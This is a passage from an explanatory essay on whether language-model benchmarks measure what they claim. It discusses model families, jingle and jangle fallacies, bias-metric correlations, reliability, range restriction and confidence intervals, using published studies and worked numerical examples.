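Experiments give more direct evidence because the researcher changes one possible cause and holds the others fixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* did this by changing the text of mathematics problems while keeping the mathematics the same. An experiment on reasoning itself would be harder, since training that improves a model's reasoning is likely to change other abilities too.

### How models differ from human test takers

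Campbell and Fiske's methods work best with many unrelated people from a known population. Models are fewer, and many are closely related. Kearns describes an early factor analysis of 29 models and a later one that kept only 591 of 3,862 after redundant models were removed. With 29 unrelated models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.37 to 0.82. This range includes 0.49, so the sample would be too small to show reliably that the construct contributed anything. With the 18,047 students in the study by Marsh and colleagues, the interval would be 0.64 to 0.66.

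Models are often related because developers build new ones from old ones. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models descended from Qwen 2.5-7B. Developers made them by training that model further on more specialised data, or by merging models, which means averaging their parameters. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B. Developers trained only six of them from scratch and made the rest from those, so the models fall into six separate groups.

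Models that share a parent can distort a correlation. Suppose that 30 of the 40 models in a table come from one parent and have kept most of its strengths and weaknesses. If the parent happens to be strong on both X and Y, its descendants will be too, and the correlation may be high even if X and Y have little in common. Yet the 30 models provide little more evidence than the parent alone.

To allow for this, Desai and colleagues grouped their 53 models into 31 families. They repeatedly drew families at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the correlations for each draw. The spread of the results shows how much the findings depend on which families happened to be in the table. If the family labels are right, this reflects the uncertainty more fairly than treating every model as a separate case.

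Family labels can be misleading. *Independence Tests for Language Models* found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. Models also acquire traits by training on another model's outputs, a process called distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examines two Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and twelve models later derived from those two. All 14 responded more like DeepSeek-R1 than the original Qwen models did. It is unclear whether an analysis by family should group such models with Qwen or with DeepSeek.

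Similar models also tend to make mistakes on the same questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that the more two models differed in how they appeared to generate text, the less likely they were to fail together.

Another difference is that a table of models is not a sample from any clear population, and selective release can change the correlations in it. If a company released a model only when it did well on X or Y, models weak on both would be missing from the table. The correlation between X and Y would usually be lower among the released models than among all the models the company trained.

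Models also vary in size far more than people vary in anything comparable. In Desai and colleagues' table, the models whose size is public range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Kearns points out that size strongly affects performance on most tasks, so what looks like an ability in a factor analysis may really be size.

The mix of models can therefore change a correlation a great deal. Suppose a researcher repeated the invented study with models of similar size, and general ability contributed only 0.09 to the variance of the scores instead of 0.49. The total variance would fall from 1 to 0.60. The correlation between two reasoning benchmarks in different formats would fall from 0.65 to (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.60, or 0.42. The correlation between reasoning and knowledge in different formats would fall further, from 0.49 to 0.15. The convergent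 evidence would then look weaker and the discriminant evidence stronger, even though the benchmarks had not changed.

Change over time may be less of a problem than it appears. Desai and colleagues analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 separately from the 26 released later, and their main findings held in both groups, though both groups were small.

Finally, developers often know which tests will be used on their models. Students also prepare for exams, but developers can change a model after each result in ways that teachers usually can't change a student. Salaudeen and colleagues note that organisations use evaluation results to decide where to direct further training, which can improve the score without improving the ability. Such training can produce agreement if developers target both X and Y, or disagreement if they target only one.

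The effect on rankings can be smaller than the effect on scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers, during which they could adapt their methods to its test images. In 2019, Recht and colleagues assembled a new test set by the same procedure and found that accuracy was about 11–14% lower, but the models kept their order. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models. Recht and colleagues took this as a sign that the drop came from subtle differences between the two sets of images, since adaptation should have made it larger for newer models.

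### From agreement to claims about ability

Freiesleben and Zezulka do not adopt the causal definition of validity. Like Salaudeen and colleagues, they apply the term to the conclusions that people draw from scores. They express the idea as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

In the formula, M(F) stands for the measurements of a set of models, A for additional assumptions and I for the conclusion. The formula means that the measurements and assumptions together imply the conclusion. A researcher states the conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against them, and limits the conclusion to what the evidence supports. In practice, this is compatible with much of what Borsboom and colleagues want, because the claim that reasoning causes differences in the scores can be one of the assumptions that need evidence.

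Broader conclusions require stronger assumptions. The narrowest conclusion is that a model's score would be about the same on an unlimited supply of similar questions. This requires that the test questions did not influence the model, that they were drawn independently from a single source, and that there are enough of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this internal validity.

A broader conclusion is that a model's rank on one benchmark will hold on other relevant benchmarks, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call external validity. Agreement between benchmarks is direct evidence for this. A conclusion about the ability itself also needs content validity, which for them covers the scoring rule as well as the questions. Agreement is much weaker evidence for content validity, because several benchmarks can have the same gap. For example, 120 of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet competition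 are dog breeds. If other image benchmarks had a similar share of dog breeds, they might agree closely with ImageNet even if their scores were poor evidence of how well models recognise furniture.

Conclusions about practical use require further evidence. GraphCast, a machine-learning model for weather forecasting, beat a leading conventional system on several measures in the WeatherBench benchmark. However, energy companies planning their supply also need to know how uncertain a forecast is, and GraphCast does not provide this. Agreement between WeatherBench and any number of other accuracy benchmarks would not supply this information.

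Freiesleben and Zezulka accept a higher rank on ImageNet as evidence of progress in image classification, but reject the idea that a model's error rate on ImageNet is its error rate at image classification in general. They draw this distinction because models' accuracy often fell sharply on other collections of photographs, while their ranking was much more stable. Part of the difficulty in generalizing the error rate is that "image classification" has no precise meaning beyond the tests researchers use for it. "Reasoning" is at least as vague, so a researcher who finds that two reasoning benchmarks disagree must first check whether their makers meant the same thing by the word.

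## When two benchmarks are about the same construct

Psychologists have names for two mistakes that come from trusting the labels on measures. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures reflect the same construct because they share a name. The jangle fallacy, a term Truman Kelley used in 1927, is assuming that two measures reflect different constructs because their names differ. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) mixes up the terms when it uses "jangle fallacy" to warn that measures of "bias" in two papers may reflect different things, which is the jingle fallacy.

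The same paper assesses 17 other papers that measure social concepts with embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers. All 17 defined their concept at least partly, but only one gave full evidence of convergent validity and none gave full evidence of discriminant validity. Readers therefore had little evidence to rule out either mistake.

Correlations alone may not reveal a jingle error. In the invented example, two reasoning benchmarks in different formats correlate at 0.65, with general ability contributing 0.49 and reasoning 0.16. Suppose that their makers meant different abilities by "reasoning", and that these abilities correlate at only 0.5 once general ability is set aside. The contribution from reasoning would fall to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.08, and the correlation between the benchmarks to 0.57. Even if the two abilities had nothing in common beyond general ability, the benchmarks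 would still correlate at 0.49.

A jangle error can make sound benchmarks look bad. If someone published a free-answer test of the same reasoning ability under the name "critical thinking", it might correlate at 0.65 with the multiple-choice reasoning benchmark. A researcher who trusted the names would take the correlation as evidence of poor discriminant validity, even though both tests measure the same ability and only the new name is at fault.

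Anyone who compares many benchmarks has to decide which ones are about the same construct. Desai and colleagues first summarised what each benchmark's paper said it measured, then grouped similar descriptions, using the HELM project's categories where they could. For example, the SGBench paper refers to "safety discrimination capabilities" and the Aegis paper to a "content safety dataset", and they put both benchmarks under "safety detection". Grouping like this guards against jangle errors but risks jingle errors, especially because many of the labels had to be broad.

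### Composite constructs

Even when two sound measures share a clear definition of a construct, they may not correlate if the construct is a composite of separate parts. The Apgar score, for example, is a quick measure of a newborn baby's condition. A doctor or midwife gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs: heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A low total means that the baby may need immediate help. The signs tend to go together, since a shortage of oxygen can affect all five, but the score does not depend on this. A baby who is not breathing properly needs help whether or not poor breathing usually comes with poor muscle tone.

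Psychologists suppose that anxiety causes both sweaty palms and certain answers on a questionnaire, so they expect the two to correlate. Statisticians call such indicators reflective. Indicators that together make up the thing measured, such as the signs in a newborn's Apgar score, are called formative. Dropping one question from a long anxiety questionnaire hardly matters, but dropping breathing from the Apgar score would change what the score means.

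Suppose a composite is the sum of four independent parts with equal variances. Each part correlates with the total at 1/√4, or 0.5, and with the other parts at 0. Two benchmarks that each cover two of the parts would correlate at 0.5 if they shared one part and at 0 if they shared none, even if both were perfectly accurate.

AI safety seems to be a composite of this sort. It includes refusing to help with weapons and avoiding stereotypes, among other things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Some parts may improve together because a developer who works hard on one is likely to work on the others, but an overall safety score would make sense even if they didn't. A weak correlation between a benchmark for refusals and a benchmark for stereotypes is therefore no evidence against either benchmark. Narrower labels may not solve the problem. Desai and colleagues divided safety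 into seven concepts and still found that benchmarks of the same concept often agreed only weakly.

They suggest that these concepts may also have several dimensions. That is plausible, but researchers could explain away any failure to converge in the same way. A researcher who relies on this explanation should list the dimensions in advance and check that different measures of the same dimension agree.

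Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tried something similar with gender stereotypes. They compared StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks with nearly the same format. Both contain pairs of sentences, one of which fits a stereotype, and the score depends on how often a model assigns that sentence the higher probability. Across a set of models, scores on the two benchmarks had a Spearman correlation of only 0.325. Correcting or removing faulty items raised it to 0.447.

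Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then sorted the items using categories from social psychology, such as personality, behaviour and appearance. StereoSet's items were mainly about personality, such as a sentence calling a man a brute, while CrowS-Pairs' items were mainly about behaviour, such as a sentence about a wife's duty to wash the dishes. Balancing the two sets across the categories raised the correlation to 0.667. The study tested only a few older models, such as BERT, and versions of them altered to reduce bias, so the exact figures may not hold for other models. Still, the increase suggests that the original benchmarks disagreed partly because they covered the same categories in different proportions.

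### Finding test items for a stated use

Someone choosing a model may care less about a general construct than about a particular use. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, describe a search tool for such people. The user describes a use in ordinary language, and the tool finds relevant items among about 70,000 from some 20 benchmark suites. It works in three steps:

1. A language model writes three short test questions for the use, in varied formats such as multiple choice and filling in a blank. Searching for the user's own words works less well, because benchmark items rarely name the skill they test.
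2. An embedding model turns these questions and all the stored items into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. The tool takes the items closest to each of the three questions, pools them and keeps the best matches.
3. A language model removes items that are plainly off the subject.

When the tool returned 20 items, a language model judge rated 89% of them at least partly relevant for academic topics, 84% for general skills and 56% for specific applications, such as studying for an exam. For requests to write a function in Python, 87% of the items it found were fully relevant, compared with 10% for Go. A "programming" score based on these suites would therefore mostly measure performance in a few languages.

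To study convergent validity, Diddee and colleagues took about 20 uses that already had a dedicated benchmark. They tested eight open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on both the dedicated and the retrieved items, and scored each item by its original benchmark's rule. Ten people with experience in language processing had also judged the relevance of the retrieved items. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average for these uses was 0.58, well below the language model's 0.88. Diddee and colleagues therefore analysed only the uses with a human average of at least 0.5, which means "partially relevant".

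Small sets of items rank models less reliably than large ones, so the analysis had to allow for size. Suppose that the tool retrieves 50 items for a use and the dedicated benchmark has 1,000. Diddee and colleagues define rank divergence as the difference between two Kendall correlations, each averaged over 50 random draws:

Δ = τ_gold − τ_ret

Here τ_gold is the correlation between the ranking on all 1,000 dedicated items and the ranking on a random 50 of them. It shows how much agreement is possible with so few items. τ_ret is the correlation between the ranking on the 50 retrieved items and the ranking on a random 50 dedicated items. If τ_gold is 0.8 and τ_ret is 0.3, then Δ is 0.5. Eight models make 28 pairs, so a Δ of 0.5 means seven more pairs are in opposite orders than the small number of items would explain.

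Rank divergence varied widely. For some uses, the retrieved items ranked the models almost as the dedicated benchmark did, but for others τ_ret was near zero or negative. As a check, Diddee and colleagues compared the rankings from pairs of random samples of the same dedicated benchmark. For most uses, the agreement within these pairs was nearly as high as τ_gold, so the dedicated rankings were fairly stable.

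The evidence has two weaknesses. With only eight models, τ between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.29, so moderate divergences may be due to chance. Diddee and colleagues also worded each request in several ways and, according to their appendix, chose for each model the wording that retrieved the items it did best on. Different models may therefore have answered different items, which could by itself have changed the ranking.

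After reading the items behind the reversed rankings, Diddee and colleagues proposed three causes:

- The format or the scoring rule differs.
- The benchmarks interpret the skill differently. For "solving puzzles", an item from BIG-bench Hard requires the model to count coloured objects on a desk, while one from AlpacaEval is a request for help from someone who has never done a crossword.
- One set tests a skill directly and the other sets it in a practical situation. For "writing programs", HumanEval includes a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together, while an InfoBench item concerns an algorithm that someone has devised during a job interview.

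If the benchmarks interpret a shared term differently or test different situations, they measure slightly different constructs. Their formats can differ even when the construct is the same. Diddee and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### The Hindu religion example

Diddee and colleagues illustrate a change of format or scoring with the example of a user who wants to learn about Hinduism. The dedicated benchmark is Hindu Knowledge, a multiple-choice task from the BIG-bench collection. The tool also retrieved items from HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. One of these passages comes from a guide to learning about ancient Hinduism. Some of the best models on Hindu Knowledge ranked close to last on the HellaSwag items.

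The scoring rule is probably not the reason, because Diddee and colleagues list both benchmarks as scored by accuracy. The formats differ, but so does the knowledge the items require. A model needs to know some mythology to answer the question about the elephant, but it could choose a sensible next step in a study guide, such as finding a good book, without knowing any. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that items in HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, contain typing errors and nonsensical text, which give models shortcuts to the answer.

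The two sets of items therefore share a topic but probably not a construct, so the reversal is little evidence against Hindu Knowledge as a test of mythology. A researcher could check this by writing items about gods and items about study methods, each both as questions to answer and as passages to continue. If the models' ranking depended mainly on the content, the constructs would differ, whereas if it depended mainly on the format, the format would be responsible for the reversal.

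Both sets may be poor guides for a user who wants to learn about Hinduism from a model. Hindu Knowledge, for example, does not cover the origins of the sacred texts, and multiple-choice questions are a poor test of how well a model explains something.

### Shared definitions and shared data

An earlier paper, *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023), examined whether benchmarks agree more when they share a definition or when they share data. It studied compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a system that has learned "walk twice" and "jump" should follow the command "jump twice" correctly.

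The study used four datasets. In SCAN, a model turns simple commands into sequences of actions, and in COGS it turns English sentences into logical formulas. In GeoQuery and Spider, it turns questions into database queries. Programs generated the sentences in SCAN and COGS from rules, while people wrote those in GeoQuery and Spider.

Researchers had divided each dataset into training and test items in several ways, called splits. Each type of split in effect defines compositional generalisation differently. In a length split, for instance, the training items are short and the test items are long, so generalising means handling longer combinations. Sun and colleagues trained six kinds of model, from simple neural networks to the pretrained models T5 and BART, on each of 18 splits and ranked them by how often their output was exactly right.

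They measured agreement with Kendall correlations, which they called concurrence. The term came from a 2021 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues, who had found that many question-answering benchmarks agreed despite their different content. Benchmarks of compositional generalisation agreed much less:

| Rankings compared | Average concurrence |
|---|---|
| Same split, different random seeds | 0.76 |
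| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 |
| Same dataset, different types of split | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same type of split | 0.32 |
| Both datasets written by people | 0.54 |
| Both datasets generated by rules | 0.22 |
| One dataset of each kind | 0.19 |

Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the threshold Sun and colleagues set for high concurrence. Random variation between training runs can't explain most of the shortfall, since repeated runs averaged 0.76.

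Sun and colleagues conclude that shared data predicts agreement better than a shared definition does, but the difference between 0.38 and 0.32 is small. With six models, reversing a single pair changes a Kendall correlation by 0.13, and the many comparisons all use the same six. It is safer to conclude that a shared definition was far from enough to produce agreement. When they compared length splits across all four datasets, concurrence ranged from −0.09 to 0.54 and averaged 0.16.

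High concurrence did not clearly show a shared ability either. Five of the ten highest values involved a random split, which does not specifically test new combinations. For example, the random split of GeoQuery had a concurrence of 0.84 with a split of Spider that did test them. Only one of the ten pairs had different datasets but the same type of split.

Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the words in three datasets with meaningless strings of letters. Accuracy fell sharply for the pretrained models but not for the others. Concurrence between the original and altered splits was between 0.23 and 0.69, even though the type of split and the sentence structure stayed the same. The original rankings must have depended partly on which models had already learned the words in pretraining.

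### Bias inside a model and bias in its use

Research on social bias had run into the same difficulty. Before large language models became common, many language systems relied on word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Stereotypes in the text affect the numbers, so "engineer" may be closer to "he" than to "she". Researchers often tried to make systems fairer by reducing such associations, assuming that this would also reduce bias in the applications that used the embeddings.

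Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the assumption. They measured bias in the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For each word w, the test computes

s(w) = average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words

It then takes the average of s for one set of words, such as those about careers, and subtracts the average for another set, such as those about family. It divides this difference by the standard deviation of s to get the final score, which is zero if the two averages are equal.

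For each embedding, they trained an application and measured how much worse it performed for one group than for another. Some applications worked out which person a pronoun refers to. The team measured bias in these with WinoBias, a set of sentences in which, for example, "she" sometimes refers to a nurse and sometimes to a farmer. Other applications detected hate speech in English or Spanish. The team then altered the embeddings to make them more or less biased, retrained the applications and measured bias in both the embeddings and the applications again.

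No correlation held across all the tasks and languages. The clearest, a moderate positive correlation for the pronoun task, appeared with word2vec embeddings but not with fastText, the other embedding method used. In English hate-speech detection there was no overall relationship. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to measure bias in applications directly.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, argued that most of the comparisons had involved different biases. For instance, one of the WEAT word lists was about mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias is about occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings for each comparison, using occupations from WinoBias in the association test. The Spearman correlations with bias in the pronoun task were between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with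 −0.22 to 0.11 for the original word lists. Even with matched words, correlations with bias in hate-speech detection remained weak, between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggested that this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

The high correlations support only a narrow claim, because Katô and Miyao used the WinoBias words and related ones both to alter the embeddings and to measure them. They were deliberately changing the association that both measures detect. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows how much a correlation can depend on such overlap. It re-examined a measure of bias inside language models that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when both used the same dataset. When the internal measure used a different dataset, the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025). Agreement that depends on using the same words or sentences supports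 a claim about, say, gender and occupations, but not about gender bias in general.

Results for language models have been mixed. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), some studies found weak correlations when developers trained a model further for its task, while others found stronger ones when developers only prompted it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured gender bias in four models by how much more often each model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The correlations between the results with and without a prompt for the task were at least 0.94.

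However, these correlations are across 40 occupations within each model. They show that a model's stereotypes stay much the same under prompting, but not that the most biased model in one test is the most biased in the other. Llama 3 8B had the largest average bias of the four models without a task prompt but only the third largest when the prompt included examples. Testing whether two benchmarks rank models alike requires the correlation across models, though four models are too few to settle the question.

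Abdullah X (2026) compared eight recent models in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*. In one test, each model was given a Chilean surname and distributed 100 points among outcomes of higher and lower social status. In another, it assessed applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the name. Across the models, the effect of an upper-class surname on the points correlated at 0.20 with its effect on the decisions.

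Abdullah X concludes that association and treatment are distinct constructs. The correlation is weak support for this, because with eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. For most models, the decisions also hardly differed by surname, which left little variation for anything to correlate with. The effect sizes are better evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave upper-class surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, yet the surname had almost no effect on its decisions. A benchmark for such associations would have given a false idea of how the model treats applicants.

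### What to specify before computing a correlation

Bean and colleagues provide a checklist for benchmark makers that covers defining the phenomenon, choosing and scoring tasks, and interpreting the results. They suggest using it on existing benchmarks too. Comparing two benchmarks requires a few further decisions, which the invented reasoning benchmarks can illustrate.

The researcher first needs a definition of reasoning that says what it excludes. For example, reasoning might be defined as drawing conclusions that follow from stated premises, without outside facts. People who have not seen the benchmarks' names can then read a sample of items from each and judge whether the items fit the definition. This would catch a case like the HellaSwag passage, which matches the topic of Hinduism but requires little knowledge of it.

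If reasoning has several parts, such as deduction and planning, the researcher should say whether they expect the parts to correlate and how much of each benchmark tests each part. If two benchmarks test the parts in different proportions, they need to be rebalanced, as with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, or compared separately on each part.

The researcher also has to say which models the claim covers and whether higher or lower scores are better. The direction can cause confusion when some scores measure a fault. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models and found that most correlations between internal measures of bias and bias in an application were negative. This was expected, because a high score on the application measure meant more bias.

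Finally, the researcher should predict a pattern of correlations, such as the one Campbell and Fiske's second criterion requires. Suppose the reasoning benchmarks then correlated at 0.50 with each other and at 0.49 with knowledge benchmarks in the other format. A researcher who had already confirmed that the items fit one definition could not easily blame this result on two meanings of "reasoning".

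## How agreement is computed and how high it can go

Two benchmarks can measure the same construct and still correlate weakly, because random error in the scores lowers the correlation. Statisticians call this attenuation. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, credits the psychologist Charles Spearman with showing in 1904 how to correct for it.

### Unreliable scores

The correlation that a researcher observes depends on the true correlation and on the reliability of both benchmarks:

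observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.90 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The observed correlation will be about 0.62, which is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities (0.69). Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.69, so a researcher who required 0.70 would probably reject the benchmarks whatever they measured.

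To correct for attenuation, the researcher divides the observed correlation by the same square root, which turns 0.62 back into 0.90. In the invented matrix of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, every reliability is 0.90, so the correction raises all the correlations by the same proportion. The convergent correlation rises from 0.65 to 0.72, but the correlation between different constructs in the same format rises from 0.74 to 0.82, so the benchmarks still fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion.

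The correction matters more when reliabilities differ. In Kelley and Krey's study, the word-association scores for courtesy had a reliability of only 0.28. Correcting for this raises their correlation with classmates' ratings from 0.13 to 0.25, still far below the 0.74 correlation between ratings of courtesy and honesty.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. This would be false if, for example, the same faulty settings lowered a model's score on both benchmarks. The result also depends on accurate reliability estimates. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.75 would be corrected to 1.08. A correlation can't exceed 1, so at least one of the three numbers must be inaccurate.

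Reducing the error is safer than correcting for it. If the benchmark with a reliability of 0.6 had four times as many questions of the same kind, its reliability would rise to about 0.86, and the observed correlation would rise from 0.62 to 0.75.

Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, gives a way to calculate reliability from the standard deviation (SD) of the scores and their typical standard error (SE):

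reliability = (SD² − SE²) / SD²

For a model that answers about half of a benchmark's questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 9 percentage points with 30 questions and 1.6 points with 1,000. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is about 0.55 for the short benchmark and 0.98 for the long one. This calculation somewhat understates the reliability of short benchmarks, because all the models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores together.

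### Estimating a benchmark's noise

To estimate a benchmark's reliability, a researcher has to decide what counts as repeating the measurement. Asking a model the same questions again shows only the chance variation in its answers. Writing new questions also shows how much the score depends on the choice of questions, and retraining the model shows how much it depends on randomness in training.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied how chance during training affects benchmark scores. Developers often compare training datasets on small models before training a large one, and they need to know whether a difference in scores reflects the data or luck. The team trained ten one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values, and ten more that differed only in the order of the training data. The spread of scores within each group directly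 measures the noise.

Repeating the training of a large model is too expensive, so the team looked for a cheaper measure. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the scores of these copies go up and down even near the end. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model covered a range of 1.7 percentage points. Heineman and colleagues define noise as

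noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints' scores / their average

Across benchmarks, this measure accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from starting values and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. Five checkpoints gave a rough estimate, and 20 usually gave one within 20% of the value from all 30.

Noise matters less if the models' scores are far apart. The team therefore defines signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a set of similar-sized models, divided by their average score, then divides signal by noise. If models score between 40 and 50 with an average of 45, and a typical model's checkpoints also average 45 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10/0.5, or 20.

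To test the ratio, they used models trained on 25 different datasets and checked whether small models ranked the datasets in the same order as models of one billion parameters. They report the share of pairs in the same order, which they call decision accuracy. It is another form of the Kendall correlation:

τ = 2 × decision accuracy − 1

A decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.6. The signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, but signal alone and noise alone had little relationship with decision accuracy.

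Changing the scoring rule sometimes had a large effect on agreement. On HellaSwag, the usual score is the share of questions a model gets right. When the team instead scored how much probability each model gave to the correct answer, decision accuracy rose from 74.3% to 95.3%, equivalent to a rise in Kendall correlation from 0.49 to 0.91. The questions and training datasets were the same, so the lower agreement was due to the usual scoring rule. However, a steadier score is not always more valid. On a mathematics benchmark, the probability a model gives to a written solution may be poor evidence of whether it could find the solution itself.

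Noise between checkpoints is the right measure for comparing training methods. It matters less for comparing finished models, whose abilities no longer change. The error in those comparisons comes from the choice of questions and from chance in the answers, and repeated runs like those of Hochlehnert and colleagues are a better guide.

### A narrow range of models

Correlations also depend on how much the models differ from one another. Suppose X and Y correlate at 0.90 across a wide range of models, X measures ability without error, and both sets of scores have a variance of 1. Differences in ability then account for 0.81 (0.90²) of the variance in Y, and other influences account for the remaining 0.19.

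Suppose the researcher keeps only models of similar ability, so that the standard deviation of X shrinks to 40% of its former value. The variance of X falls to 0.4², or 0.16, and the part of Y's variance that comes from ability falls to 0.81 × 0.16, or 0.13. The other influences still contribute 0.19. The correlation drops to √(0.13 / 0.32), or about 0.64, although neither benchmark has changed.

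Psychologists call this range restriction, and they encounter it when they compare entrance exam scores with the later results of admitted students. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it predicts the order of merit among the successful candidates. An exam may separate strong applicants from weak ones very well and still be a poor predictor of how the admitted students will rank. Comparing benchmarks only on the best current models carries the same risk.

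The drop is larger if X contains error, because a narrow range also lowers reliability. Suppose X has a reliability of 0.90 across all models, so error makes up 0.10 of a total variance of 1. If the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to 40% of its original value, the total variance falls to 0.16 but the error variance stays at 0.10. By the formula in *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, the reliability is then about 0.38.

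A wide range of ability among the models raises the correlation. A correlation of 0.50 would rise to about 0.76 if adding much weaker and much stronger models doubled the spread of ability. Each figure would be correct for its own set of models. Someone who only wants to tell good models from bad ones can rely on the higher figure, but someone choosing among the top five needs the lower one.

Some formulas estimate what the correlation would be over the full range. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes that the standard ones assume a straight-line relationship with equal scatter along it. Benchmarks on which the best models get nearly everything right are unlikely to meet this assumption. The researcher also needs to know the spread in the full population. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* warns that this is often guesswork even for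 job applicants, and the full population of AI models is harder to define.

### Compressed scores in a study of 21 judges

A benchmark can also give similar scores to models that differ greatly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found an example when they used three benchmarks to test 21 language models that judge other models' answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which human experts chose the better of two answers or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct verdicts, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of answers, each with one answer labelled as better.

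The score was Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the labels, corrected for chance. It is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a judge that agrees perfectly.

| Benchmark | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.376 | 0.511 | 0.135 |
| RewardBench | 0.616 | 0.898 | 0.282 |
| JudgeBench | 0.271 | 0.875 | 0.604 |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 was 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Llama's kappa was only 0.035 higher than Minimax's on MT-Bench. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of a kappa there is roughly 0.015, so this gap could easily be due to chance. On JudgeBench, Minimax's kappa was 0.432 higher than Llama's.

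The published ranks give a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.50 between MT-Bench and either of the others. Norman and colleagues attribute the unstable ranks to compression and to differences in what the benchmarks measure. MT-Bench tests whether a judge shares people's preferences, while JudgeBench tests whether it can recognise a correct answer.

Noise alone probably can't explain the low correlations. The MT-Bench kappas have a standard deviation of about 0.034, so by Schumacker's formula their reliability is roughly 0.8, which would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.9. The kappas are so compressed that the order of the judges in the middle of the MT-Bench table is nearly meaningless, but most of the disagreement between the benchmarks probably has another cause, such as the difference in constructs.

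The study also shows that repeated runs can overstate a judge's reliability. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time it judged the same pairs, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. But when Norman and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

### Too few models

A correlation from a small number of models is uncertain even if every score is exact. To find a confidence interval, statisticians first convert the correlation r to

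z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For a correlation of 0.70 among ten models, z is 0.87 and its standard error is 0.38. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.92. The same observed correlation is much more informative with more models:

| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed 0.70 |
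|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 |

These intervals are for Pearson correlations between roughly bell-shaped scores, and they assume that the models are independent. Models often aren't independent, because many share a developer or parent model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar models' mistakes are, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%. On both leaderboards, models from the same company made more similar mistakes than models from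 different companies.

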